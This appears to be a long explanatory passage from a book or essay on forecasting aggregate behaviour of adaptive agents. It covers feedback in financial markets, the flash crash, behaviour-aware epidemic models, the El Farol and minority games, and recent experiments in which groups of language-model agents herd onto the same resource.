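*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same futures and found no such rise, estimating n at about 1 throughout 1998–2011. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of up to 30 minutes and assumed that the influence of a price change fades exponentially. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month periods and let the influence fade much more slowly.

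They also showed how the apparent rise could have come about. They simulated markets in which n was always exactly 1 but reactions became quicker over the years, then applied a method like Filimonov and Sornette's. The estimated n rose steadily because the method missed aftershocks that came more than 30 minutes after the event that triggered them. Many aftershocks came that late in the early years, but fewer did as reactions sped up.

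This explains the original result convincingly, but it doesn't prove that n was really 1. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) notes that Filimonov and Sornette responded with a paper on the pitfalls of estimating n when influence fades slowly. They objected, among other things, that if the background rate changes during a long period, the method can indicate strong self-excitation where none exists. Long windows can therefore push the estimate up, while short ones push it down.

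Both sides agree that feedback within half an hour increased. The shortest reaction time in Hardiman and colleagues' model fell exponentially, at roughly the pace that computer chips improved. A fund that trades once a month might not notice the difference, but someone with 30 seconds to react to a falling price would.

### Trading volume became burstier

At least one regularity changed as high-frequency trading spread. Smith (2010), in *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?*, tracked the dollar value of trading in 14 US stocks, second by second, from 2002 to 2009. Earlier researchers had found that this value fluctuated much like random noise over periods of less than an hour, so a busy minute did not make the next one more likely to be busy.

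The Hurst exponent H measures such clustering. It is 0.5 for random noise and higher when busy moments bunch together. The total value traded in 100 seconds typically fluctuates 10 times as much as the value traded in one second if H is 0.5, but 16 times as much if H is 0.6. For stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, H stayed near 0.5 until about 2005 and rose to 0.6 or more within a few years, after new rules made high-frequency trading easier. The rise began earlier on NASDAQ, which had adopted electronic trading sooner.

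Smith sorted trades by size and found that small trades had been clustered all along, while trades of more than 1,500 shares had not. Neither group changed much, but small trades became a far larger share of the total. A change in the mix of traders can therefore alter an aggregate pattern even if every type of trader keeps behaving as before.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell to almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below its previous close, then recovered most of the sudden drop within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Filimonov and Sornette counted up to 194 price changes per second in S&P 500 futures during the crash, compared with an average of about 1.5 per second in 2008.

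The US market regulators' joint report, published that September, emphasized one large order, an investment firm's program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly sold them to one another. If this raised the volume to 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

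The exchange where the futures traded objected that the firm's order was only a small part of that day's volume. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to related charges the next year. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, a response rule that seemed harmless on ordinary days became part of a crash once selling pressure was high enough.

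Markets had crashed long before algorithmic trading, including in October 1987, when the Dow lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. The 2010 crash was more unusual in how quickly prices fell and recovered. Cont's list already includes extreme returns and bursts of volatility, so a market could match all 11 patterns whether or not it was prone to flash crashes. The list would therefore be a poor way to detect that risk.

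Much shorter spikes may be a better candidate for new aggregate behavior. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Neil Johnson et al., 2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US stocks between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. In each one, the price moved at least 10 times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. The statistics of these events changed as their duration fell below about a second. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a shift to a market in which only machines are fast enough to take part.

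In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed most mini flash crashes to a type of order that US rules allow, which lets a trader buy or sell through several price levels on one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, one impatient trader may be enough to cause a spike when few orders are waiting, even if no algorithms are interacting. The two explanations call for different remedies, since changing the rules for one type of order would do little about a feedback loop between programs.

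### Do profitable patterns disappear?

Finance researchers have published many patterns that investors could use, such as stocks with certain features earning higher returns than others. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff compared the returns from 97 of these patterns over three periods: the period covered by the original researchers' data, the period between the end of those data and publication, and the period after publication.

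Average returns were 26% lower than in the original data during the period before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that had earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% after. McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the pattern and traded on it. Patterns held up better among stocks that were risky or expensive to trade, as we would expect if traders caused the decline.

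This suggests that patterns disappear if traders can profit from them and persist otherwise. Much of the other evidence fits. If a rise in one minute reliably predicted a rise in the next, traders would buy immediately and the second rise would come early. Returns on the Dow stocks did have a sizable negative correlation from one trade to the next, between −0.35 and −0.5. But this is typical of prices bouncing between what buyers bid and what sellers ask, and the gap between the two makes the bounce hard to profit from.

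In Vasaikar's data on Apple stock, buy orders tended to follow other buy orders, in a pattern that faded slowly. Yet price changes over periods from 10 seconds to five minutes were close to unpredictable. Traders apparently removed the predictability from prices, where they could have profited from it, but left it in the flow of orders.

Traders can profit from volatility clustering, so the rule needs refining. Options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, are worth more when volatility is high. A trader who can forecast a volatile week better than others can buy options before their price rises. This competition corrects option prices but doesn't necessarily make the week calmer. Trading on a pattern can weaken it when the trades themselves counteract it. Likewise, a fund that knows the square-root law can plan its purchases better, but buying the shares still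 moves the price.

Other evidence fits less well. After publication, the patterns that McLean and Pontiff studied still earned 42% of their original returns on average. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller's *Anomalies across the globe* (2020) examined 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Trading costs and risk could explain why profitable patterns survive, but only if they are measured separately. Otherwise, any pattern that lasts can be declared unprofitable after the fact, which makes the rule impossible to disprove.

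The claim that patterns persist if nobody can profit from them is even weaker. Trading volume from one minute to the next used to resemble random noise, and nobody could make money simply from knowing this, but the pattern faded as small, fast trades took over the market. Predicting the change would have required knowing how the new traders placed their orders and what share of the market they would gain.

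## Why did epidemic forecasts fail when people changed their behavior?

Most epidemic models treated the rate of contact between people as a constant, but people can change their habits within days. Alessandro Vespignani, who models epidemics, points out in a Northeastern University article (2025) that rain falls whether or not everyone opens an umbrella, whereas an epidemic spreads differently once people become careful.

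### The SIR model

The basic model divides a population into three groups. S is the share of people who are susceptible, meaning that they can still catch the disease. I is the share who are infectious, and R is the share who have recovered or died. The shares change over time t according to

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI.

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The removal rate γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The product SI comes from assuming that everyone mixes at random, which makes SIR a mean-field theory, like the simplified model of magnets.

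The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infectious person infects when nobody is immune. If an infectious person infects someone every two days and stays infectious for six days, R₀ is 3. The number of infectious people grows until only a third of the population is still susceptible, because from then on each infectious person infects fewer than one other on average. At that peak, about 30% of the population is infectious.

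The model also predicts how many people catch the disease in total. Dividing the first equation by S and adding up over the whole epidemic gives ln S∞ = −β × T, where S∞ is the share who never catch it and T is the sum of I over time. Everyone who catches the disease eventually leaves the infectious group, so γ × T equals A, the share who ever catch it. Combining the two gives the final-size formula:

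A = 1 − e^(−R₀A).

A appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by guessing a value and correcting it repeatedly. With R₀ = 3, a guess of 100% gives 95.0%, which gives 94.2%, and the values settle at 94%. This is well above the two-thirds at which infections start to fall, because many people are still infectious when two-thirds have been infected.

This forecast uses only three shares of the population and two rates, with no record of who infected whom. Those five numbers are enough to predict the epidemic's course as long as β, the transmission rate, stays constant. But if 1% of infections are fatal, a population of 10 million would suffer 94,000 deaths, with about 5,000 a day at the peak. People would probably meet less often as deaths rose, which would lower β.

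### Plateaus and waves

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people respond to deaths. They started from an SEIR model, which adds a group E of "exposed" people who have caught the disease but can't pass it on yet, and replaced β with

β / (1 + (δ/δ_c)^k).

Here δ is the current death rate, δ_c is the death rate at which people cut transmission in half, and k describes how abruptly they respond.

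With R₀ = 3, infections hold steady early in the epidemic if people cut transmission to a third, so that each infectious person infects one other. This happens when

δ = δ_c (R₀ − 1)^(1/k).

Suppose a population of 10 million halves transmission when deaths reach 50 a day. Deaths level off near 100 a day if k is 1, and near 71 if k is 2. They stay near that level because people relax when deaths fall below it, which makes infections rise again, and become more careful when deaths climb above it. A hundred deaths a day means about 10,000 new infections a day, or 0.1% of the population, so the plateau could last more than a year before immunity ended it.

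But people can respond only to past deaths, which reflect infections from weeks earlier. In a hypothetical city, each infected person infects three others a week later, 1% of infections are fatal, and people halve transmission when weekly deaths reach 100 (with k = 1). The table shows new infections per week if people could respond immediately to the deaths that each week's infections will cause, and if they respond two weeks late. The example ignores immunity, which builds up slowly in a large city.

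| Week | Immediate response | Response two weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 19,300 | 88,300 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 2,800 |
| 15 | 20,000 | 76,900 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 3,300 |

With the delay, infections soar before people notice, then collapse because people stay careful after the danger has passed. Weitz and colleagues likewise found that lengthening the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days made deaths oscillate more. If people also responded to the total number of deaths so far, which never falls, deaths declined steadily instead of leveling off.

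In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 deaths in many US states did fall much more slowly than they had risen. But when Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's data on people's movements in 17 states, they found that in most of them people began moving around more before deaths had peaked, while the model predicted that they would wait. The researchers could reproduce the pattern by adding fatigue and lasting precautions, such as masks, to the model. They offered this as a proof of concept, so other combinations may explain the data equally well.

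### The Ebola projections

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, on the outbreak in West Africa. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), the paper estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The correction multiplied reported cases by 2.5, according to Infection Control Today.

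By November 2015, the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported just over 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths in those two countries and Guinea combined, according to *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*. The uncorrected projection was about 20 times the reported number of cases, even though it covered one country fewer and ended ten months earlier. In September 2014, the WHO itself had projected more than 20,000 cases by November. The total passed 20,000 later than that, and The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* put it at just over 22,000 when the epidemic was nearing its end.

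The WHO projection assumed no change in control measures, and the CDC projection assumed no additional interventions or changes in community behavior. When the CDC revised its estimates the following January, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier figures described what could happen if nobody did anything to slow the disease. Since then, governments and aid groups had built treatment units and handed out home care kits, and communities had changed their behavior.

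That November, a writer for *Nature* argued that data from the ground contradicted the published projections. Twenty-four researchers replied that forecasts are sometimes wrong "because they work", as the headline of the Santa Fe Institute's *Op-ed* (2014) put it. Their reply, *Ebola* (Rivers, 2014), argued that case counts below the projected baseline were an early sign that the response was having an effect. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, credits the worst-case projection with helping to set off a massive global response. In the same model, each month of delay roughly tripled the number of cases at the peak. Governments need this kind of comparison when deciding how fast to act.

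This defense is reasonable, since a warning that prompts action isn't meant to come true, but it makes the projection nearly impossible to test. If there are fewer cases than a model predicted without intervention, either the intervention worked or the model overestimated the growth, and the case count alone can't show which. Ebola also spread in clusters, such as families, and models that assume random mixing tend to overestimate how far such a disease will spread.

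The official response doesn't explain every overestimate. According to *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, even models that included various containment measures predicted far more Ebola cases than occurred. The paper attributes the gap to changes people made on their own, without coordination.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

COVID-19 forecasters could not use this excuse as easily. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which asked teams for unconditional forecasts, which were supposed to allow for anything that governments, the public or the virus might do. By May 2022, the Hub had collected 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

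*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 of these models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The score penalized forecasts for giving a wide range and for missing the outcome. One of the 28 models was a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths, with a range of uncertainty around that number. Nine of the other 27 did no better than the baseline.

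The Hub's ensemble produced the best forecasts overall. It combined the submitted models, usually by taking the median of their forecasts, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, while some individual models' ranges did so less than 50% of the time.

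Errors grew with the forecast horizon. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, with 2.9 to 4 times as much error as at one week. Much of the increase came from underestimating how far deaths could rise. Yet 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks, compared with only 11 at one week, because the baseline relies on last week's number, which also becomes less accurate as a forecast over time.

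The forecasts were least reliable when the trend was changing fast. Cramer and colleagues looked closely at four waves and found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some places, including North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Combining the models in the Hub doesn't remove an error that most of them share, just as combining the shopping agents doesn't remove their common bias. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behavior would change during the forecast period.

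### Adding a response to the model

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) used the Hub's archive to test which kinds of model predicted best. It compared 490,210 forecasts from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021, of weekly deaths in 57 locations up to 20 weeks ahead. Models that fitted curves to past data did well when forecasting up to four or five weeks ahead. Beyond that, models that represented how infection spreads did better, especially if their makers reset them to match the latest data before each forecast.

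Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple model of their own, SEIRb, in which the "b" stands for behavior. It uses the four SEIR groups and the transmission rate

β = β₀ w / (1 + a f)^g,

where β₀ is the rate before anyone responds, w is the effect of the weather, f is the risk of death as people currently perceive it, and a and g describe how strongly they respond. Perceived risk lags behind actual deaths, and the lag can be longer when deaths are falling than when they are rising. The model leaves out age, travel, hospitals, vaccines and new variants.

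SEIRb ranked among the top ten models at short horizons and second at most horizons beyond five weeks. It also had lower errors than the median of all the models. Without its response to deaths, it did worse than most of the individual models on the Hub. That response improved the forecasts more than any other feature the researchers tested, yet they could confirm only one Hub model with anything similar. In that model, restrictions began when projected deaths passed eight per million people a day.

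The public's response may also explain why the baseline, which copied last week's deaths, was so hard to beat. When infections grow, people become careful until each case leads to fewer than one new case, and when infections shrink, they relax until each case leads to more than one. This keeps pulling that number back toward one, where infections stay level from week to week. Forecasters who copied last week's deaths were therefore unknowingly allowing for some of the public's response.

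The Hub's teams made their forecasts in real time, whereas SEIRb was built afterward. It used only data available on each forecast date, but its developers acknowledge that hindsight probably influenced its design. States also had their waves at similar times, so a model could rank well across many locations by getting one national peak right. The comparison ends before vaccination and the Delta variant changed the course of deaths, and the developers expect that SEIRb would need more detail to account for them.

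Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023), in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, fitted a similarly simple rule with three parameters, in which people adjust their contacts according to the number of cases and how fast it is growing. Its forecasts of cases one, three and four weeks ahead were comparable to those of the Hub's ensemble, which drew on more than 30 models. The rule also implied that cases would settle above zero, because people relax when cases become rare. To eliminate the disease, people would have to respond to something that doesn't fall when current cases do, such as total cases since the start of the epidemic.

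*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) examines whether it is better to measure behavior or to calculate it. It compares three models of the first COVID-19 wave in nine places, including London and Bogotá. The first model takes changes in behavior from Google's mobility data. The second moves susceptible people into and out of a "risk-averse" group, and the third reduces transmission directly as reported deaths rise.

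After allowing for the number of parameters, the mobility model fit past deaths best in five places and the risk-averse group model in four. In forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the typical error relative to a baseline of constant deaths was 0.64 for the risk-averse group model, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the model that responded directly to deaths. These forecasts used death counts as later corrected, which forecasters didn't have at the time.

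Real data on movement thus had no clear advantage over a formula for how people respond. One reason is that movement can change without a matching change in infections. In early 2020, people in Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, moved less as the global emergency began, and the mobility model wrongly estimated that the local epidemic had already peaked. Another reason is that forecasters have to guess future movement, often by assuming that people will keep moving as much as they do now.

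### Misjudging the disease itself

Models without behavior can also give a false picture of the disease. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, between March and July 2020. One kept transmission constant, and three let it fall as deaths rose, each with a different formula. All three behavioral models fitted better than the constant one in at least 18 of the 20 places. Each had an extra parameter, which can itself improve the fit, but a statistical comparison designed to account for this gave the same result.

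In all 20 places, the constant model gave a lower R₀ but a larger total number of infections. Compared with one of the behavioral models, its R₀ was typically lower by 1.26, and its estimate of the share of people infected was typically higher by 3 percentage points. This seems paradoxical, because under the final-size formula a less contagious disease infects fewer people. The formula gives a total of 80% for R₀ = 2 and 94% for R₀ = 3.

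In the constant model, infections can fall only when the virus runs short of susceptible people, so a decline implies that many have already caught the disease. In a behavioral model, the wave can end while most people are still susceptible, because they have become careful. This model also needs a higher initial transmission rate to match the early growth in deaths, since caution soon lowers the rate.

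Pant and colleagues checked this by creating artificial epidemics with known values of R₀. The constant model made the same two errors, and they grew as the simulated people responded more strongly. The researchers also proved that if two models have the same R₀, reducing transmission can never increase the total number of infections. The final-size formula then becomes

A ≤ 1 − e^(−R₀A),

so for R₀ = 3 the total can be at most 94%, whatever formula describes the response.

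The evidence from the states covers only one wave, and people who avoid infection in one wave can still catch the disease in the next. Pant and colleagues also left out places where deaths had not fallen far enough by July, including some with long plateaus. New York was one of the two places where the constant model did better, even though people there changed their behavior dramatically. Deaths there rose and fell at similar speeds, perhaps because the response was so fast. The shape of a death curve is therefore an unreliable guide to how much people changed their behavior.

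Models can also fit the data well yet disagree about how contagious the disease is. For Santiago de Chile, Gozzi and colleagues estimated an R₀ of 4.2 with the mobility model but 1.9 and 1.8 with the other two, although all three reproduced the general shape of the wave. An aggregate model can therefore forecast deaths reasonably well without showing how much of the outcome is due to the virus and how much to people's behavior.

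### When the forecast changes the epidemic

People also respond to forecasts, so a forecast can change the epidemic it predicts, which is known as performative prediction. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added this response to an SIR model. In one version, people adjust their contacts in response to the current number of infections. In another, they respond to a forecast of the peak, which forecasters keep updating as contacts change.

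Their simulated disease is extremely contagious, with an R₀ of 10 if nobody responds. The contact rate is 1 in normal times, and people who hear that a share f of the population will be infected at the peak move toward a contact rate of

K = 1 − 0.8f².

If people did not change their behavior, 67% of the population would be infected at the peak. If forecasters announce 67%, people move toward a contact rate of 0.64, which would lower the peak to 55%. If forecasters then announce 55%, people relax to a contact rate of 0.75, and the expected peak rises to 60%. A forecast of about 59% would still be correct after people reacted to it, like the forecast of traffic on the bridge.

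Record and Pershing found that the peak was about 12% lower when people responded quickly to forecasts, equivalent to a drop from 67% to 59%, but only about 8% lower when they responded quickly to current infections. Forecasts had a larger advantage when people were slow to act. With a response time of about 10 time units, reacting to current infections barely lowered the peak, while reacting to the forecast still achieved most of the possible reduction.

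In this model, a forecast that was too high lowered the peak further, while one that was too low made the peak worse. Record and Pershing ask whether forecasters should therefore exaggerate. They note that trust builds up over a series of forecasts, but their simulated public never loses trust, so the model can't show whether the short-term benefit of exaggerating outweighs the harm of being ignored later. Their percentages also depend on a formula for how the public responds, which they chose for its simplicity and did not estimate from a real outbreak.

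### Re-estimating the response

The improved models still left out each person's reasoning. SEIRb described the public's response in a whole state with a few numbers, yet competed with far more elaborate models. The old summary of the epidemic lacked closure, and adding perceived risk, also an aggregate quantity, restored much of it.

But the strength of people's response also changed. Rahmandad and colleagues estimated SEIRb's parameters separately for each state and forecast date, so the model's forecasting record doesn't show that one set of parameters would have worked throughout. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* (2025), a dissertation, found that people's sensitivity to the state of the epidemic varied with total deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue. It also found that estimates from early in a pandemic are often biased, and that reliable ones require data from at least one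 full wave, which is too late for the forecasts governments need most urgently.

In Japan, *Inferring the timing of individual mobility decisions from accommodation reservation data* found that the epidemic situation explained most changes in people's movements during the first wave. Its estimates became less accurate in later waves, which the study attributes to people getting used to COVID-19. New variants can cause a similar problem even if behavior stays the same. If a model attributes every change in transmission to behavior, the rise caused by a more contagious strain will be mistaken for people becoming careless.

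This is a version of the Lucas critique. Making the contact rate depend on deaths let forecasters anticipate changes that had previously surprised them, but it added parameters that could also shift. Forecasters can keep up with gradual shifts, such as those caused by fatigue, by re-estimating the parameters often, but they can't detect an abrupt shift this way, such as one caused by the arrival of a vaccine, until it begins to show in the data.

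Re-estimation also helps less when a government wants to know what will happen if it lifts a rule. The models used by Gozzi and colleagues and by Pant and colleagues don't separate the precautions people chose from those governments ordered. Suppose contacts have fallen by half, and the history of deaths fits two explanations equally well: people are staying home out of fear, or they are staying home because restaurants are closed. If the cause is fear, reopening restaurants may change little, but if it is the closures, contacts could rebound within days.

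Many modelers entered policies into their models by hand. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* counted 48 models that included behavior. Of these, 32 used measurements of people's movements or social contacts, and most of the others changed behavior on the dates when new policies took effect. Using policy dates can describe a past lockdown well, but to predict the effects of the next one, a modeler has to assume that people will comply as they did before.

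## How well has complex adaptive systems research predicted aggregates?

Epidemiologists first assumed that people's habits never changed and added behavior after their forecasts failed, whereas researchers who study complex adaptive systems start with parts that learn. The computer scientist John Holland applied that term to economies, ecosystems and immune systems, in which many components keep revising their rules in response to one another. Much of this research developed around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, founded in 1984 by a group of scientists, many of them from the nearby Los Alamos laboratory. Philip Anderson, who had written *More Is Different*, helped bring economists there in 1987, and the economist Brian Arthur ran the institute's first program on the economy.

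An aggregate law that held while its parts learned would be a much better precedent for AI agents than the gas laws. But much of the field's evidence consists of simulations that reproduce patterns researchers already knew about. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti observe that agent-based models, which give each component a rule and compute the aggregate result, typically replicate stylized facts but cannot forecast an economy. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) dates the move toward real forecasting to the last few years. Reproducing a known pattern is weak evidence because a modeler with dozens of adjustable rules can keep changing them until the pattern appears, which is impossible with a forecast published before the outcome.

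### Patterns and particulars

Forecasts also differ in how specific they are. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished predicting a pattern from predicting particular events. The theory of evolution can't predict which species will appear next, but it rules out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Hayek considered pattern predictions scientific because observations can contradict them. He thought they were often the best anyone could do for economies and minds, since nobody can collect all the facts a detailed prediction would need.

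In the headphone market, "fewer agents will buy if the price goes up" is a pattern, while "5,800 agents will buy next week" is a particular.

### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) introduced the field's best-known model. Every week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them go. They can't consult each other and know only the attendance in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and nobody goes if they expect 60 or more.

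Arthur gave each simulated person a random handful of simple predictors, such as "the same as last week" or "last week's number mirrored around 50". If 35 people came last week, the first predicts 35 and the second predicts 65. Each person acted on whichever of their predictors had been most accurate so far.

In Arthur's El Farol bar model, average attendance always settled at 60, though the predictors in use kept changing. If 70% of them forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 of the 100 people would come. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then gain credibility, and more people would start going. Arthur compared the result to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go.

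The El Farol model successfully predicts that attendance settles around 60, at least in simulation, but it reveals little about how people think. Challet's *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that even zero-intelligence agents organize themselves around the bar's comfort level, so the 60 comes from the size of the bar.

Arthur also wrote that he would be surprised if more intelligent, open-ended predictors changed his model's results in any qualitative way. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline, 1999) tested this by letting the simulated people invent new predictors. Each person had ten formulas that calculated attendance from up to ten past weeks. Before every decision, the formulas went through ten rounds of random mutation, and after each round the person kept the ten that best fit the last 12 weeks.

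None of the 300 simulated histories settled at 60. Attendance averaged 56.3, and its standard deviation in a typical run was about 18 people. If each person had independently attended with a probability of 60%, the standard deviation would have been about 5.

Fogel and colleagues' results contain an aggregate law, even though they concluded that we shouldn't expect such systems to have an equilibrium. They counted how often each level of attendance followed each other level, and used those counts to calculate how common every level should be in the long run. Attendance in 300 new simulations matched the calculated distribution. Learning that never settles can still have stable statistics, much as the speeds of gas molecules do. But they had to measure this distribution from simulations, whereas anyone could have guessed Arthur's figure of 60 from the bar's capacity.

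### The minority game

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into a game that more closely resembles physicists' models of magnets. In each round, an odd number of players, N, each choose one of two groups, and everyone in the smaller group wins a point. All players see which group won in each of the last m rounds. If m is 3, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A strategy is a table with one choice for each history. Each player gets two random strategies at the start and always uses the one that would have won more often so far.

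Each group averages close to half the players, so the informative measure is how far group sizes stray from half, because large swings mean few winners. If 101 players chose by flipping coins, the size of a group would typically differ from half by about 5.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated the game with different memory lengths. With 101 players and short memories, the swings were much larger than if players had chosen by coin flip. They were smallest at a memory of six rounds, where the players did better than chance even though nobody coordinated them. With longer memories, the swings slowly rose back to the coin-flip level.

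They then varied the number of players and found that the results fell on nearly the same curve. If σ is the standard deviation of a group's size, σ²/N depends almost entirely on

z = 2^m / N,

the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. Going from 101 players with a memory of six rounds to 403 players with a memory of eight barely changes z, so σ should double, because N is four times as large. Someone can predict this without knowing any player's strategies.

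The large swings at low z come from a simple cycle. When a history first appears, players split roughly evenly between the two groups. If group 1 wins, every strategy that recommended group 1 after that history gains a point. The next time the history appears, players tend to choose group 1 unless both of their strategies recommend group 0, which is true of only a quarter of players. About 75% therefore choose group 1 and lose. Strategies that recommended group 0 then gain a point, which restores the balance until the cycle starts again.

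If there are far more histories than players, the players' strategies have too little in common to produce such herds, and the players behave almost as if they chose at random. The best results come when the ratio of histories to players is between these two extremes.

Individual rounds remain unpredictable to the players at low z. When players could remember four rounds, for example, the two groups won equally often after every four-round history. Competition had removed all the information the players could use. Five-round histories still contained some, but no player could remember that far back.

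### Solving the game

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, solved a version of the game analytically for very large populations. Let A be the number of players in one group minus the number in the other. The average of A², which measures the players' total losses, has two parts:

average of A² ≈ H + ½ Σ (1 − cᵢ²).

H measures how well the public information predicts the winner. The sum measures the noise from players who switch between strategies. In the sum, cᵢ is +1 or −1 for a player who always uses the same strategy and 0 for a player who uses both equally often.

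Each player is only trying to pick the better of two strategies, but together their choices reduce H to its lowest possible value. This let the physicists use methods developed for spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact in random but fixed ways. They calculated that the lowest H is zero when z is below 0.3374 and positive above it. Simulations by Savit and colleagues, with at most 1,001 players, had put the turning point near 0.5.

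Below the critical ratio, the solution is less complete, and the size of the swings also depends on how the players initially rate their strategies and how sharply they react to score changes.

The minority game is the clearest case of statistical mechanics working on components that adapt, but its players adapt only by choosing between two randomly assigned strategies that they can never replace. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* identifies these random assignments with the frozen interactions in a spin glass, which makes physicists' tools applicable. Savit and colleagues warned that letting players discover new strategies might drastically change the game's behavior, perhaps by eliminating the regime with large swings.

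The players must also respond to the same information. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the real record of winners with a random one and got the same fluctuations, as long as every player saw the same record. When each player saw a different one, the results were the same as for coin flips. However, the later paper *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* used up to 3,232 players and found that real and random records give different fluctuations when the ratio is below about 0.2. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* shows how to calculate the difference.

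The most fragile assumption is that players, when they rate a strategy they didn't use, ignore how using it would have changed the sizes of the groups. Challet and colleagues found that players who take this effect into account reach a different outcome with much smaller losses. The difference does not vanish as the population grows, even though the correction is only about 1% of the typical imbalance between groups with 10,000 players. The ratio z therefore predicts the fluctuations only for a particular learning rule, and a seemingly negligible change to that rule can alter the aggregate.

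### Language models in the same games

Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone at the bar had the same set of predictors. Populations of AI agents that run on the same model come close to this situation.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 language-model agents sent jobs to two servers, one with room for six jobs per round and the other for two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups. Half the jobs were still waiting after two rounds, which would have been enough to finish them all if the agents had spread out. Jobs finished sooner when the request counts were hidden.

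In another experiment, they gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared a number. Both kinds of group chose each server about as often overall, so someone who knew only those frequencies would have missed the difference. As in Cavagna's simulations, the aggregate depended on whether individuals saw the same information.

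*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four language models in a version of El Farol. Larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, although the comparison did not fully control for other differences between the runs. Players who go at random, with a probability matched to the capacity, would exceed it in only 26% to 31% of rounds in the two setups with reported figures.

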